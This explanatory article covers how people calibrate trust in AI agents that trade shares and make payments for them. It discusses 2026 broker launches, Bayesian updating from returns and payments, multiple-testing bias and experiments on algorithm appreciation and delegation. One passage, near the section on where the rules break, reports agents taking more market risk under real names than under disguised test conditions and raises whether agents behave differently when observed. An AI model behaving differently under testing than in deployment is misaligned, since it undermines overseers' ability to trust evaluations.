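# How users calibrate trust in AI agents they delegate money to

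## What it means to hand money to an AI agent

In finance, an AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out transactions for a person, such as buying shares, rebalancing a portfolio or paying for a flight. The person who hands over decisions about their money is the principal, a term economists also use for someone who hires a fund manager. People have long delegated their money, but in 2026 several brokers and crypto exchanges began letting ordinary customers delegate it to general-purpose AI models, the same ones many of those customers already used to write emails.

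Users have to decide how much authority to give an AI agent over their money. An unreliable agent with too much authority can lose money that a little checking would have saved, but users who give an agent too little end up doing work by hand that the software could have done, perhaps better. Psychologists and economists have studied this choice mostly through older automated investment services and laboratory experiments with simulated algorithms, because trading agents for the general public barely existed before 2026.

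### Three grades of delegation

At the lowest level, the software gives advice and the person decides, as when someone asks a chatbot whether to sell their Ford shares and then makes up their own mind. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) call this consultation in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They reserve "delegation" for cases where the user transfers the decision itself, for instance by letting the AI's answer stand without revision. By their definition, a user who acts on a chatbot's advice without reconsidering it has delegated the decision, even though the product has not changed.

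A robo-adviser, an automated service that builds and rebalances an investment portfolio by fixed rules or optimisation, takes over more. The customer answers questions about goals and risk tolerance, and the service chooses a mix, say 60% shares and 40% bonds. Suppose the customer puts in $10,000, shares rise 20% and bonds stay flat. The portfolio now holds $7,200 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, so shares make up about 64% of it. To restore the mix, the service sells $480 of shares and buys bonds with the proceeds. It makes this trade without asking the customer, but a customer who knew the rule could have worked it out in advance.

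An AI agent acts on a general instruction that leaves many decisions open. *Robinhood is Now Open to Agents*, the US brokerage app's launch announcement (Robinhood, 2026), describes an investor who believes in semiconductors and has an agent build a portfolio, watch for new companies and analyst upgrades, and "rebalance toward the strongest opportunities at a regular cadence". The agent has to decide which companies qualify and what makes an opportunity strong, so the user delegates the interpretation of the order as well as its execution. In a payments example from Robinhood, a pet owner asks for a durable, five-star dog toy for no more than $30. The price limit is exact, but the agent has to decide what counts as durable.

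In practice, the levels of authority overlap. An agent told to buy $200 of Ford stock has almost nothing to interpret. An agent that needs approval for every trade works much like an adviser, if the user reads what they approve. How much authority a user has given depends on the instruction and the settings, and the product's name is a poor guide to either.

### The agents on sale in 2026

Public, another US brokerage app, began rolling out a service called Agents on 31 March, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood followed on 27 May by letting customers connect outside agents to its platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software. At first, these agents could trade only shares. The same day, Robinhood launched a credit card that lets agents make purchases up to a limit the customer sets. Customers receive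 an alert whenever the agent trades and can pause the agent at any time, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). Robinhood did not expect a mass audience at first. One of its product executives told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted to learn from early adopters who would bring their own tools.

Competitors moved quickly. According to Finder, Coinbase launched its agent tool for crypto on 11 June and SoFi launched Composer in late June. In Europe, Scalable Capital became the first bank to let customers trade real money through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, on 25 August, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026). *Interactive Brokers Adds AI Search and Earnings Summaries* (Chen, 2026) reports that by early December, Interactive Brokers was letting eligible clients authorise agents to trade shares and options worldwide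 without the client confirming each order.

With most of these services, customers still had to connect an agent themselves. Robinhood removed that step with Robinhood Agents, which it announced on 29 September and built into its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) put the potential audience at roughly 29 million, the company's whole customer base, and expected all of them to get access that week. Robinhood was more cautious, promising the agents "soon" to eligible US customers. A month later its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said they were live but at an early stage.

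Setting up an agent takes a few minutes. The customer names the agent, opens a separate account for it and picks a model. In the demonstration Roberts watched, the options were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The customer then moves money into the new account, and the agent can trade only with that money. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent that a customer connects from outside can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can place trades only in its own.

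The customer then instructs the agent in plain English, either with a single order or with a strategy worked out in conversation with the agent. Robinhood has also announced Loops, a feature for standing instructions that an agent repeats around the clock, such as checking the market every morning and buying if certain conditions hold. Customers can cap how much the agent may trade at a time and require it to ask before each trade. Robinhood (2026) stated in its September announcement, *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket*, that this approval setting is on by default and that customers can change it at any time. The credit card for agents launched with approval off by default, so customers who want to approve each purchase have to opt in. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears any losses the agent makes.

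Use is growing from a small base. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, about half a percent of Robinhood's customers. Tenev said on the company's 27 October earnings call that these accounts held over $250 million, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is around $1,700 per account if the number of accounts had not changed since September, and less if it had grown. Agents controlled well under a tenth of one percent of the nearly $400 billion in assets on the platform. People seem to be trying the product with modest sums, though a few large accounts may be raising the average, and some of the 150,000 customers may never have traded through an agent.

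Robinhood reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times a day for each of 150,000 accounts. Roberts described this as agents "transacting", but the count also includes looking up prices and reading portfolios, which probably make up most of it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust here means the principal's belief about how well the agent will perform and whether it will act in their interest. Reliance is the principal's behaviour, meaning how much money, authority or unchecked action they give the agent. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but a long-standing account of automation, which Biswas and colleagues draw on, explains why they can differ. People compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves, and are more likely to rely on the machine when their trust in it is greater.

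One person can trust an agent more than another does and still rely on it less. Suppose an agent carries out 90 of every 100 instructions correctly. Ana thinks it gets 95 right, but she believes she would get 98 right herself, so she places her own orders. Ben thinks it gets only 80 right, but he knows that he forgets things and would get about 70 right himself, so he hands the job over.

Calibration is the match between a user's trust or reliance and the agent's actual reliability on the task. Neither Ana's nor Ben's trust is well calibrated, since Ana's estimate of the agent is 5 points too high and Ben's is 10 too low. Ben is still right to rely on the agent, because it gets 90 orders in a hundred right and he gets 70. Whether Ana is right to place her own orders depends on her own accuracy. If she really gets 98 right, she should carry on. If she gets only 85 right, she makes five more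 mistakes per hundred than the agent would. She is then underrelying on the agent, which means giving it less authority than its reliability justifies, even though she overestimates it. Overreliance is giving it more authority than its reliability justifies. Correcting Ana's estimate of the agent would not fix her underreliance, because it comes from overestimating her own accuracy.

How closely a principal should check an agent's work also depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent gets one order in ten wrong. If a mistake costs $5 on average, leaving an order unchecked costs an average of 50 cents, which is probably less than a minute of the principal's attention is worth. If a mistake costs $500, leaving an order unchecked costs an average of $50. A sensible principal could therefore check only the large orders, even if they believe the agent is equally accurate on small ones.

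The words "on the task in question" matter in the definition because people let their trust in an AI on one task affect their trust in it on another. Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a fixed accuracy in each. At every trial, a participant either accepted the AI's answer or acted independently. Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's success at one task did not predict its success at the next. These estimates also predicted reliance on the AI better than participants' confidence in themselves did. None of the tasks involved money, so the size of the effect may differ in a brokerage account. But a customer who picks a familiar chatbot to trade with could make the same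 mistake and treat its fluent emails as evidence that it picks stocks well.

Three more terms name common departures from good calibration. Algorithm aversion is avoiding an algorithm that performs at least as well as the human alternative. Some researchers use the term only when people avoid the algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Automation bias is following an automated system's output, or failing to notice its mistakes, despite available evidence that the output is wrong.

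### What is peculiar to money

People can usually tell at once whether an AI's grammar correction is right, but financial results are a much poorer guide to whether an agent acted correctly. A sound purchase can lose money because the whole market fell. This is a market loss, which any sensible strategy would have suffered. An agent error is a loss the agent caused by doing the wrong thing, such as misreading an instruction or paying the wrong amount. The account balance doesn't show which kind of loss occurred, and it can hide a mistake altogether. If an agent buys shares in the wrong company because two names look alike, and those shares rise by 10%, the customer sees a profit and may well trust the agent more.

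An agent's skill also takes many months, and often many years, to show in its returns. Over a month or a quarter, the return on a handful of shares depends largely on the market and luck, so a poor agent can easily match a good one, or even beat it. The customer can much more easily check whether the agent followed instructions, by comparing the order with the request on the same day. A customer may therefore learn fairly soon that an agent is obedient while knowing almost nothing about whether its strategy is any good.

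Some of an agent's actions also can't be undone. A customer who regrets a sale can buy the shares again, but at the new price and perhaps with a tax bill. Disconnecting the agent prevents further trades but doesn't reverse the ones it has already made. Robinhood warns in its launch disclosures that AI-driven strategies can move quickly and "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Instructions that run overnight make this worse, because the customer may sleep through an entire series of bad trades. The resulting losses carry over to the next day, unlike wrong answers in a laboratory task, where each trial begins from the same place.

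Finally, the company that supplies the agent may earn more when the agent does more. Transactions brought in about 61% of Robinhood's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $867 million of $1.42 billion, according to SmartArena's *Robinhood* (2026). That covers all its customers' trading, and agents can account for only a tiny share of it. Robinhood also plans to charge for the agents' use of AI models by the token, the unit of text a model processes, though one of the cheaper models is free until the end of the year. By contrast, a robo-adviser typically charges a percentage of the assets it manages, so it gains nothing from an extra trade.

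This bears on the half of trust that concerns whose interest the agent serves, which a customer cannot settle by watching whether the agent carries out orders correctly. It is not evidence that Robinhood's agents trade too much, though frequent trading is not a good sign in itself. *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026), a column in Advisor Perspectives, points out that most people who trade individual stocks lose money or underperform. An agent might do better, but one that checks the market every morning has far more occasions to trade than a person who looks once a month. Each trade has a cost even without a commission, because buyers pay slightly more for a share than sellers receive.

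## How much trust a track record justifies

After a year with a trading agent, a customer has one annual return and perhaps several hundred completed orders. A few simple formulas show how much the return and the orders should each change the customer's opinion of the agent.

### Learning from returns

Suppose the customer wants to know how much more than cash the agent would earn in an average year. Economists call this the expected excess return. Nobody can observe it directly, because each year's result scatters around it. If the customer's uncertainty and the yearly scatter both follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes a simple form:

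new estimate = old estimate + k × (observed return − old estimate)

Here k is the precision of one observation divided by the sum of that precision and the precision of the prior, which is the customer's belief before the new result. Precision is one divided by the square of the standard deviation, so a vague belief or a noisy return has low precision. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule in its model of customers in a Vanguard robo-advice service. The rule is a standard that people often fail to meet. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants revised their estimates of an AI's accuracy about half as far as Bayes' rule requires.

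For example, a customer might expect an agent to earn 3% a year above cash, with a standard deviation of 4%, which means they see about a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between −1% and 7%. The agent's returns have a volatility of 15% a year. The precision of the prior is 1/0.04², or 625, and the precision of one year's return is 1/0.15², or about 44.4. So k is 44.4/(625 + 44.4), or about 0.066.

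If the agent finishes the year 20% behind cash, 23 points worse than the customer expected, the estimate should fall by 0.066 × 23, or about 1.5 points, to roughly 1.5%. After this loss, the customer should still expect the agent to beat cash. If the agent instead finishes 30% ahead, the estimate should rise only to about 4.8%. Shorter periods justify even smaller changes. After a month at −5%, the estimate should drop from 3% to about 2.6%.

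The changes are small because this customer's prior carries as much weight as 14 years of returns (625 divided by 44.4). A second year at −20% would bring the estimate down to about 0.1%, and a third would push it below zero. A customer with a vaguer prior should react more strongly:

| Standard deviation of the prior | k | Estimate after a year at −20% | Estimate after a year at +30% |
|---|---|---|---|
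| 2% | 0.017 | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 4% | 0.066 | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 0.308 | −4.1% | 11.3% |

Someone who dismisses an agent after one bad year isn't necessarily breaking the rule, because they may have started with very little idea of what to expect. But a starting belief with a standard deviation of 10% implies about a one-in-six chance that the agent beats cash by more than 13% a year on average, which is hard to defend for software that reads public prices and news.

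*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much trust to start with. Wang tested six language models in 91 simulated runs of trading large US shares, covering a rising market, a bear market and a crash with its rebound. For each run, Wang calculated alpha, the return left after subtracting what the agent earned by holding the market or leaning towards styles such as growth. No run had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to 0.1%).

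A customer choosing a general-purpose agent should therefore probably start by expecting an alpha of zero or slightly less. On that assumption, most of the 3% in the example is the return from owning shares, which an index fund would also provide. Wang's models were small to mid-size and had no tools or long memory, so a customer using a stronger model has reason to be less certain of this estimate but little reason to raise it.

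### How long skill takes to show

The usual measure of a record like this is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) relates it to the t-statistic, which measures how far an average is from zero relative to its standard error. With annual figures, the t-statistic equals the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the t-statistic reaches 1.96.

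An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 15 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 1.96, since (1.96 / 0.5)² is 15.4. An agent with a ratio of 1 needs just under four years. The agent in the example earns 3% with a volatility of 15%, so its ratio is 0.2 and it would need 96 years.

Even these figures make the method look better than it is. After 15 years, an agent whose true ratio is 0.5 has only about an even chance of passing the test, because luck is as likely to have lowered its measured ratio as to have raised it. It needs about 31 years for a four-in-five chance. Statisticians call this chance the power of a test, and López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) list neglecting power and minimum sample length among five recurring mistakes in using Sharpe ratios.

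A customer who checks an agent's profit every hour learns about as much about its skill as one who checks once a year. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that for a strategy with no skill, splitting a year into more observations leaves the error in the annual Sharpe ratio unchanged, and only more years of data reduce it.

Beating cash is also a low bar, because an index fund usually does so over long periods. A customer who pays for an agent presumably wants it to beat the index. In Wang's runs, which lasted about a year each, the standard error of alpha was typically 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of around 14% would have been statistically distinguishable from zero. If that error shrinks with the square root of time, an agent with a true alpha of 2% a year would need about 50 years to reach the same threshold. O'Connor (2024),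 in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, adds that comparisons are weakest when two portfolios move independently. Ten years of data could not reliably distinguish two hedge funds with uncorrelated returns.

Language models sample their answers, which adds a source of luck that a fixed formula lacks. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model over the same period, with only the random seed changed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. By comparison, the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Two customers who gave the same model the same instructions on the same day could therefore finish the year several points apart by chance, and neither could learn anything from the difference.

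An agent's individual trades contain more information than its account balance. Wang compared each of the agents' decisions with the same decision on a random stock from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill would average the 50th percentile, and these averaged the 54th. Over 9,101 buys and sells, the average advantage over the market in the next five days was −0.10%, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. The shares the agents sold went on to beat the market by 0.32%. Few customers will run such a test, but a broker that keeps every order could run it for them. The results would be more useful than a chart of the account's growth.

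### The best of many records

So far the customer has judged one agent picked in advance. But people often come across an agent because it has done well, and that changes how much trust its record justifies.

If 1,024 agents with no skill each have an even chance of beating the market in any month, on average 512 will have a perfect record after one month, 256 after two, and one after ten. The owner of that last agent has seen ten wins in a row, but the agent still has only an even chance of winning in the eleventh month. If the agents in Robinhood's 150,000 accounts all worked independently at even odds, about 146 would win ten months running. Real agents often hold similar shares, so their streaks would come in clusters, but some customers would still have impressive records to post.

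Bailey and colleagues describe a fraud in which an investment manager emails a forecast to a large number of people, telling half that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. The manager then drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and repeats the process with the rest. After ten rounds, one recipient in 1,024 has seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to hand over their savings. A customer can end up in the same position without any fraud if they hear only about the winners. Large mutual fund groups produce a similar effect when they close their poorly performing funds.

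Simulated records are especially easy to select, because a developer can test many versions of a strategy on past prices and publish only the best. Bailey and colleagues calculate that the best of ten strategies with no skill will, on average, show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.57 over one year. For the best of 1,024, their formula gives about 3.3, well above the usual threshold for statistical significance. A developer who tests just seven such strategies can expect the best to show a ratio of 1 over two years.

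The correction depends on how many attempts there were. Harvey and Liu show that if each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. In another of their examples, a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, but the ratio falls to 0.32 after the correction if the strategy was the best of 200. Customers rarely know the number of attempts, so they can't make this correction, but they can avoid choosing a model for its luck in their own trials. If someone tries five models with no skill for three months, there is about a 49% chance that at least one will beat the market every month. If they keep that model and delete the other four, the remaining record will look impressive even though the model has no skill.

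Simulations can mislead even when the developer tries only one strategy. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When the simulation matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, partly because it traded at the day's closing price on news that came out that evening. When the simulation instead released each headline at the time it was published, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. Results also depend on assumptions about how orders fill. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) compared twelve trading policies on identical prices under six sets of these assumptions, and the policies' ranking changed most in a short, volatile test with only two assets.

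### Learning from payments and orders

A payment either goes to the right merchant for the right amount or it doesn't, so the customer can simply count failures. The matching form of Bayes' rule, the beta-binomial rule, works like a tally. The customer expresses their prior as a imaginary failures and b imaginary successes, then adds what they observe. After r failures in n real payments:

estimated failure rate = (a + r) / (a + b + n)

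Suppose a customer starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one failure in 100 payments, so a is 1 and b is 99. After 200 more payments without a failure, their estimate of the failure rate falls from 1% to 1/300, or 0.33%. If one of those 200 had failed, the estimate would be 2/300, or 0.67%. That one failure rightly doubles the estimate, but it is still below 1%, so the customer can conclude that the agent is more reliable than they first thought.

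The rule of three is a quicker calculation that needs no prior. After n payments with no failures, the customer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. If an agent fails at a rate p, the chance of n payments in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 10% after 30 payments without a failure, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000.

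That limit is a ceiling and makes a poor estimate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new X-ray contrast agent that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and with a prior that reflects this, the ceiling for the new agent is 0.11% and the estimate is 0.022%. Winkler and his colleagues argue that people should use everything they know, rather than start from a cautious figure and hope it leads to a cautious decision.

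Whether a customer should keep approving each payment can depend on whether they use the ceiling or an estimate of the failure rate. If a failure costs $500 and checking a payment takes $2 worth of attention, then after 300 clean payments the 1% ceiling gives an expected loss of $5 per unchecked payment, so checking seems worthwhile. The prior of one failure in 100 gives an estimate of 1/400, or 0.25%, and an expected loss of $1.25, so the customer can stop checking. A prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives 0.33% and leads to the same choice. After only ten clean payments, though, the two priors give 0.9% and 8.3%, so the customer's early estimate depends mostly on what they already believed.

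Both calculations assume that the customer would have noticed a failure, so n should include only payments they checked. They also assume that each payment is a separate test. Three hundred renewals of the same subscription are closer to one test than to 300 and show little about whether the agent can book a hotel.

In Wang's runs, four of 4,394 decisions produced no usable reply, a rate of 0.09%. All four came from the smallest model, a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. The other five models made roughly 3,500 decisions without such a failure, which puts their rate below about 0.1%. This is good evidence that they can return an order in the right format, but it doesn't show whether the orders were sensible.

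### Why an error tells more than a market loss

If a customer loses $500 of a $5,000 account, the amount their trust in the agent should fall depends on how much more likely that loss was with a poor agent than with a sound one.

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that their agent is poor. A sound agent would beat cash by 5% a year, and a poor one would trail it by 5%. If annual volatility is 15%, a month that ends 10% down is about 1.6 times as likely with a poor agent as with a sound one. After such a month, the customer's estimate of the chance that the agent is poor should rise from 10% to about 15%, so the agent is still probably sound.

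Now suppose the agent lost the same $500 by misreading an order. If a sound agent misreads one order in 1,000 and a poor agent one in 20, the mistake is 50 times as likely with the poor agent. Odds of 1 to 9 that the agent is poor become 50 to 9, or a chance of about 85%. The exact figures depend on the assumed error rates, but those rates would have to change a great deal to close the gap.

The second calculation does not depend on the size of the loss. A misread order that loses $5, or happens to make money, is nearly as informative as one that loses $500.

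A customer can separate a market loss from an agent error by comparing the order with the instruction, and then the loss with the market. If the account fell by 12% while the market fell by 15%, and the agent held 60% of the account in shares that move with the market, then the market caused about 9 points of the account's fall. The other 3 points came from the agent's choices or from chance. The slow learning rule for returns applies to those 3 points, because one month of losing picks is weak evidence about the agent's skill.

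An agent can follow its instructions and still lose money through bad judgement. In Wang's simulation of the 2020 crash, the agents misread no instruction, but they held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its low and only 42% at the end of June, after much of the rebound. They lost money that they would have recovered by keeping their shares. A customer who saw this would have reason to limit how far the agent may move in and out of the market, though one crash isn't enough to show that it will always sell at the wrong time.

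It was far easier to show that an agent followed an instruction than to show that it was skilled at picking shares. The 91 runs produced no convincing case of such skill. But when Wang told one model to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the average share it held in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, with a fall in all six comparisons. If the instruction had made no difference, the chance of a fall in all six would have been one in 64, so six comparisons were enough to show that the agent followed the rule.

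### Where the rules break

All of these calculations assume that the future resembles the record. That assumption can fail overnight if the provider replaces the agent's underlying model or the customer chooses a different one. The old record is then still evidence, but weaker evidence. In the beta-binomial rule, the larger the tally, the less each new payment changes the estimate. A customer with 300 clean payments and the earlier prior has a tally of 400 and an estimated failure rate of 0.25%. After a change of model, they might keep the estimate but reduce the tally to 100. If the next payment fails, the estimate should then rise to about 1.2%, compared with 0.5% under the full tally.

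A strategy that worked in one market may also fail when conditions change. In another study with three models, Wang let agents bet on falling prices. This raised their returns by 9.0 points in the bear market of 2022 but cut them by 14.4 points in 2020, when the agents placed their bets after the crash and the market then rebounded. A customer who had seen only one of those years would have confidently misjudged how the feature would perform in the other.

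Rare, large losses are more dangerous because a record can look excellent until one occurs. An agent that earns 0.8% in most months but has a 2% chance each month of losing 40% earns roughly nothing on average. Yet it has a 62% chance of going two years without such a loss, and its owner would then see gains of about 10% a year with almost no volatility. López de Prado (2017) warns in *The Sharp Razor* that the Sharpe ratio overstates skill for this kind of investment, where large losses are more common than a bell curve implies. The rule of three has a similar weakness because it counts failures without regard to their size. Three hundred clean payments of $20 are weak evidence that an agent can be trusted to send $5,000.

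An agent may also perform differently when someone is watching, partly because the supervisor blocks some of its mistakes. If an agent proposes 100 orders and the customer rejects four bad ones, the account history shows 96 good trades and no errors. The rule of three would then put the failure rate at no more than about 3%, although the agent got 4% wrong. The customer should count the rejected orders before turning off approvals.

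The agent's own behaviour may change too, because a language model's output depends on its prompt, which can include signs that the trade is a test or that a person will review it. When Wang compared disguised and real markets, agents given real company names and dates instead of code names took on more market risk in 38 of 43 comparisons, even though the underlying prices were the same. Changing names is different from changing supervision, so this result doesn't show that agents behave better when observed. But it gives a customer reason to treat a trial with pretend money, or a month of approving every order, as a record of how the agent acts under those conditions, and to start a new record with small sums when the conditions change.

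## Whom people trust before they have seen any results

A customer who opens an account for an agent has to decide how much money to put in it before the agent has made any trades. Their initial estimate of the agent's skill can last a long time, because returns should often change it only slowly. At this stage they have almost no evidence of that skill. They know that the agent is software, roughly what it is meant to do, and how the company presents it.

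Experiments have found that people start out trusting algorithms in some cases and distrusting them in others, depending largely on the task and on who else could do it. Researchers had long assumed that people start out distrustful.

### The same advice under two labels

The cleanest way to measure first trust is to give people identical advice and change only its stated source. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, did this in a series of experiments. Participants made an estimate, saw some advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers calculated how far each person moved:

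weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored it, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They all then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study and one pound below his actual weight. One group read that this was the average of other people's estimates, while the other read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were accurate, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The people who read that it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it, and the others moved theirs 30%.

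| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from an "algorithm" | Weight on advice from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing a man's weight, with one person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the last of these experiments, another 52 people chose their adviser, and 39 picked the algorithm. Logg and her colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the romance experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected participants to give more weight to the human advice.

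People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a further experiment, 671 participants learned that the human adviser was one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved about halfway towards the single person's estimate and all the way to the average of 314. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they underrelied on the algorithm by much more.

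The advice in these experiments was mostly good, so the label usually improved people's answers. But participants could not check the algorithm, and the label would presumably have made poor advice more persuasive too. None of the tasks involved investing, and participants always made the final decision.

### Why other studies find distrust

Some of the disagreement is about timing. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2015 experiments, which popularised the term "algorithm aversion", showed people turning away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in those experiments who had not yet seen any results either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent.

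Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and her colleagues had 403 people choose which estimate would determine their bonus in a task about air travel. Of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm's and their own. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups, at 3.80 and 3.72, but people were more confident in their own estimate than in a stranger's. Researchers who ask people to choose between an algorithm and themselves can therefore mistake overconfidence for distrust of algorithms.

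People are more likely to prefer a human's advice to an algorithm's when the human is an expert rather than a random participant. Logg and her colleagues cite an older study in which people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. This preference is hard to call a bias, because participants could reasonably have expected the doctor to know more.

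Experts may be the hardest to persuade. When Logg and her colleagues gave forecasting problems to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public, the professionals largely ignored advice from both people and algorithms. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than the public's. An experienced investor might likewise dismiss a good trading agent, although forecasting events such as Brexit is a different skill from managing a portfolio.

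The type of task explains much of the remaining disagreement. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, sorts tasks by whether people think AI is more capable than humans and whether they think personal treatment is needed. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they saw it as more capable and personal treatment as unnecessary, and favoured humans by 0.50 for all other tasks.

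An investment agent's work can involve both calculation and personal judgment. Restoring a portfolio to 60% shares is arithmetic, and most people would expect software to do it well. Deciding how much a 62-year-old can afford to lose depends on their health, their family and how much falling markets worry them. A customer might sensibly trust an agent with the first task but not the second, even if the same model does both.

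The first condition concerns how capable people think the AI is, and they may be wrong. MIT Sloan, whose researchers worked on the meta-analysis, cites forecasting stock trends as a case where people readily turn to AI over human experts. Yet Wang found no convincing evidence that language models can pick shares. If the human expert can't pick shares either, preferring the AI may do little harm, but trusting either of them over an index fund would be a costlier mistake.

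People don't necessarily prefer an algorithm tailored to them. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which people could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were happy from the start to delegate to one that maximised expected value (the average payout). Noticeably fewer delegated to one that tried to follow the preferences suggested by their past choices while avoiding obviously poor options. The researchers ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as a main cause. Perhaps people found it easier to trust a goal they could state in a few words. If so, a trading agent advertised as learning its owner's preferences could face more initial doubt than one advertised as tracking an index.

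### The wish to stay in charge

People can believe that an agent is better than they are at a decision and still want to make it themselves. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) looked for this preference in two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. They measured participants' willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

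Participants were no keener to delegate to the human than to the AI, which suggests that distrust of AI was not the main obstacle. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that much of what looks like algorithm aversion may be a general reluctance to give up decisions. A similar pattern would also appear if participants doubted the performance figures or thought that they themselves were exceptions.

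Customers may decline to delegate because they underestimate the agent or because they want to stay in charge, and the difference matters for calibration. Suppose a customer correctly believes that an agent would earn them $60 a year more than they earn alone, but still places their own orders. They are giving up about $60 a year to stay in charge, and more evidence of the agent's skill would probably do little to change their decision. A customer who wrongly believes that the agent would lose them $60 also places their own orders, but the evidence could change their decision.

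### Choosing who invests

*Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2020) studied a choice closer to the one a brokerage customer faces. In its online experiment, 550 working adults in Sweden made 25 investment decisions. In each, they divided 100 kronor, then about $11, among two or five assets whose returns depended on a coin toss. Afterwards they could replace their own decisions with an agent's.

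The researchers randomly offered each participant one of three agents, and the share who delegated differed widely:

| Agent on offer | Share who delegated |
|---|---|
| Investment algorithm | 37.9% |
| Finance professional who earned the same payoff as the client | 25.9% |
| Finance professional on a flat fee | 16.9% |

Most people made their own decisions whichever agent they were offered, which fits the preference for staying in charge. But the share who delegated was 12 percentage points higher for the algorithm than even for the professional with a direct stake in the result. Those who delegated were willing to pay similar amounts for all three agents, between 31 and 35 kronor on average.

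Changing only how the professional was paid moved delegation by 9 points, so participants thought about whose interest the agent would serve. An algorithm written by researchers earns no commission, which may explain part of its lead. Users have less reason to give a broker's agent the same trust if the broker earns more when its customers trade more.

Participants who reported more trust in a questionnaire were also more likely to delegate. A participant whose trust in investment algorithms was one standard deviation higher was about 17 percentage points more likely to delegate to the algorithm. The corresponding figures for the two kinds of professional were 12 and 7 points, but the differences between the three figures were not statistically significant.

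Participants who had made worse investment decisions, and so had more to gain from help, were somewhat more likely to delegate to the algorithm. The likelihood of delegating fell by about 8 points for each standard deviation increase in decision quality. General scores on financial literacy and numeracy did not predict who delegated, so people may have been responding to their experience of this particular task.

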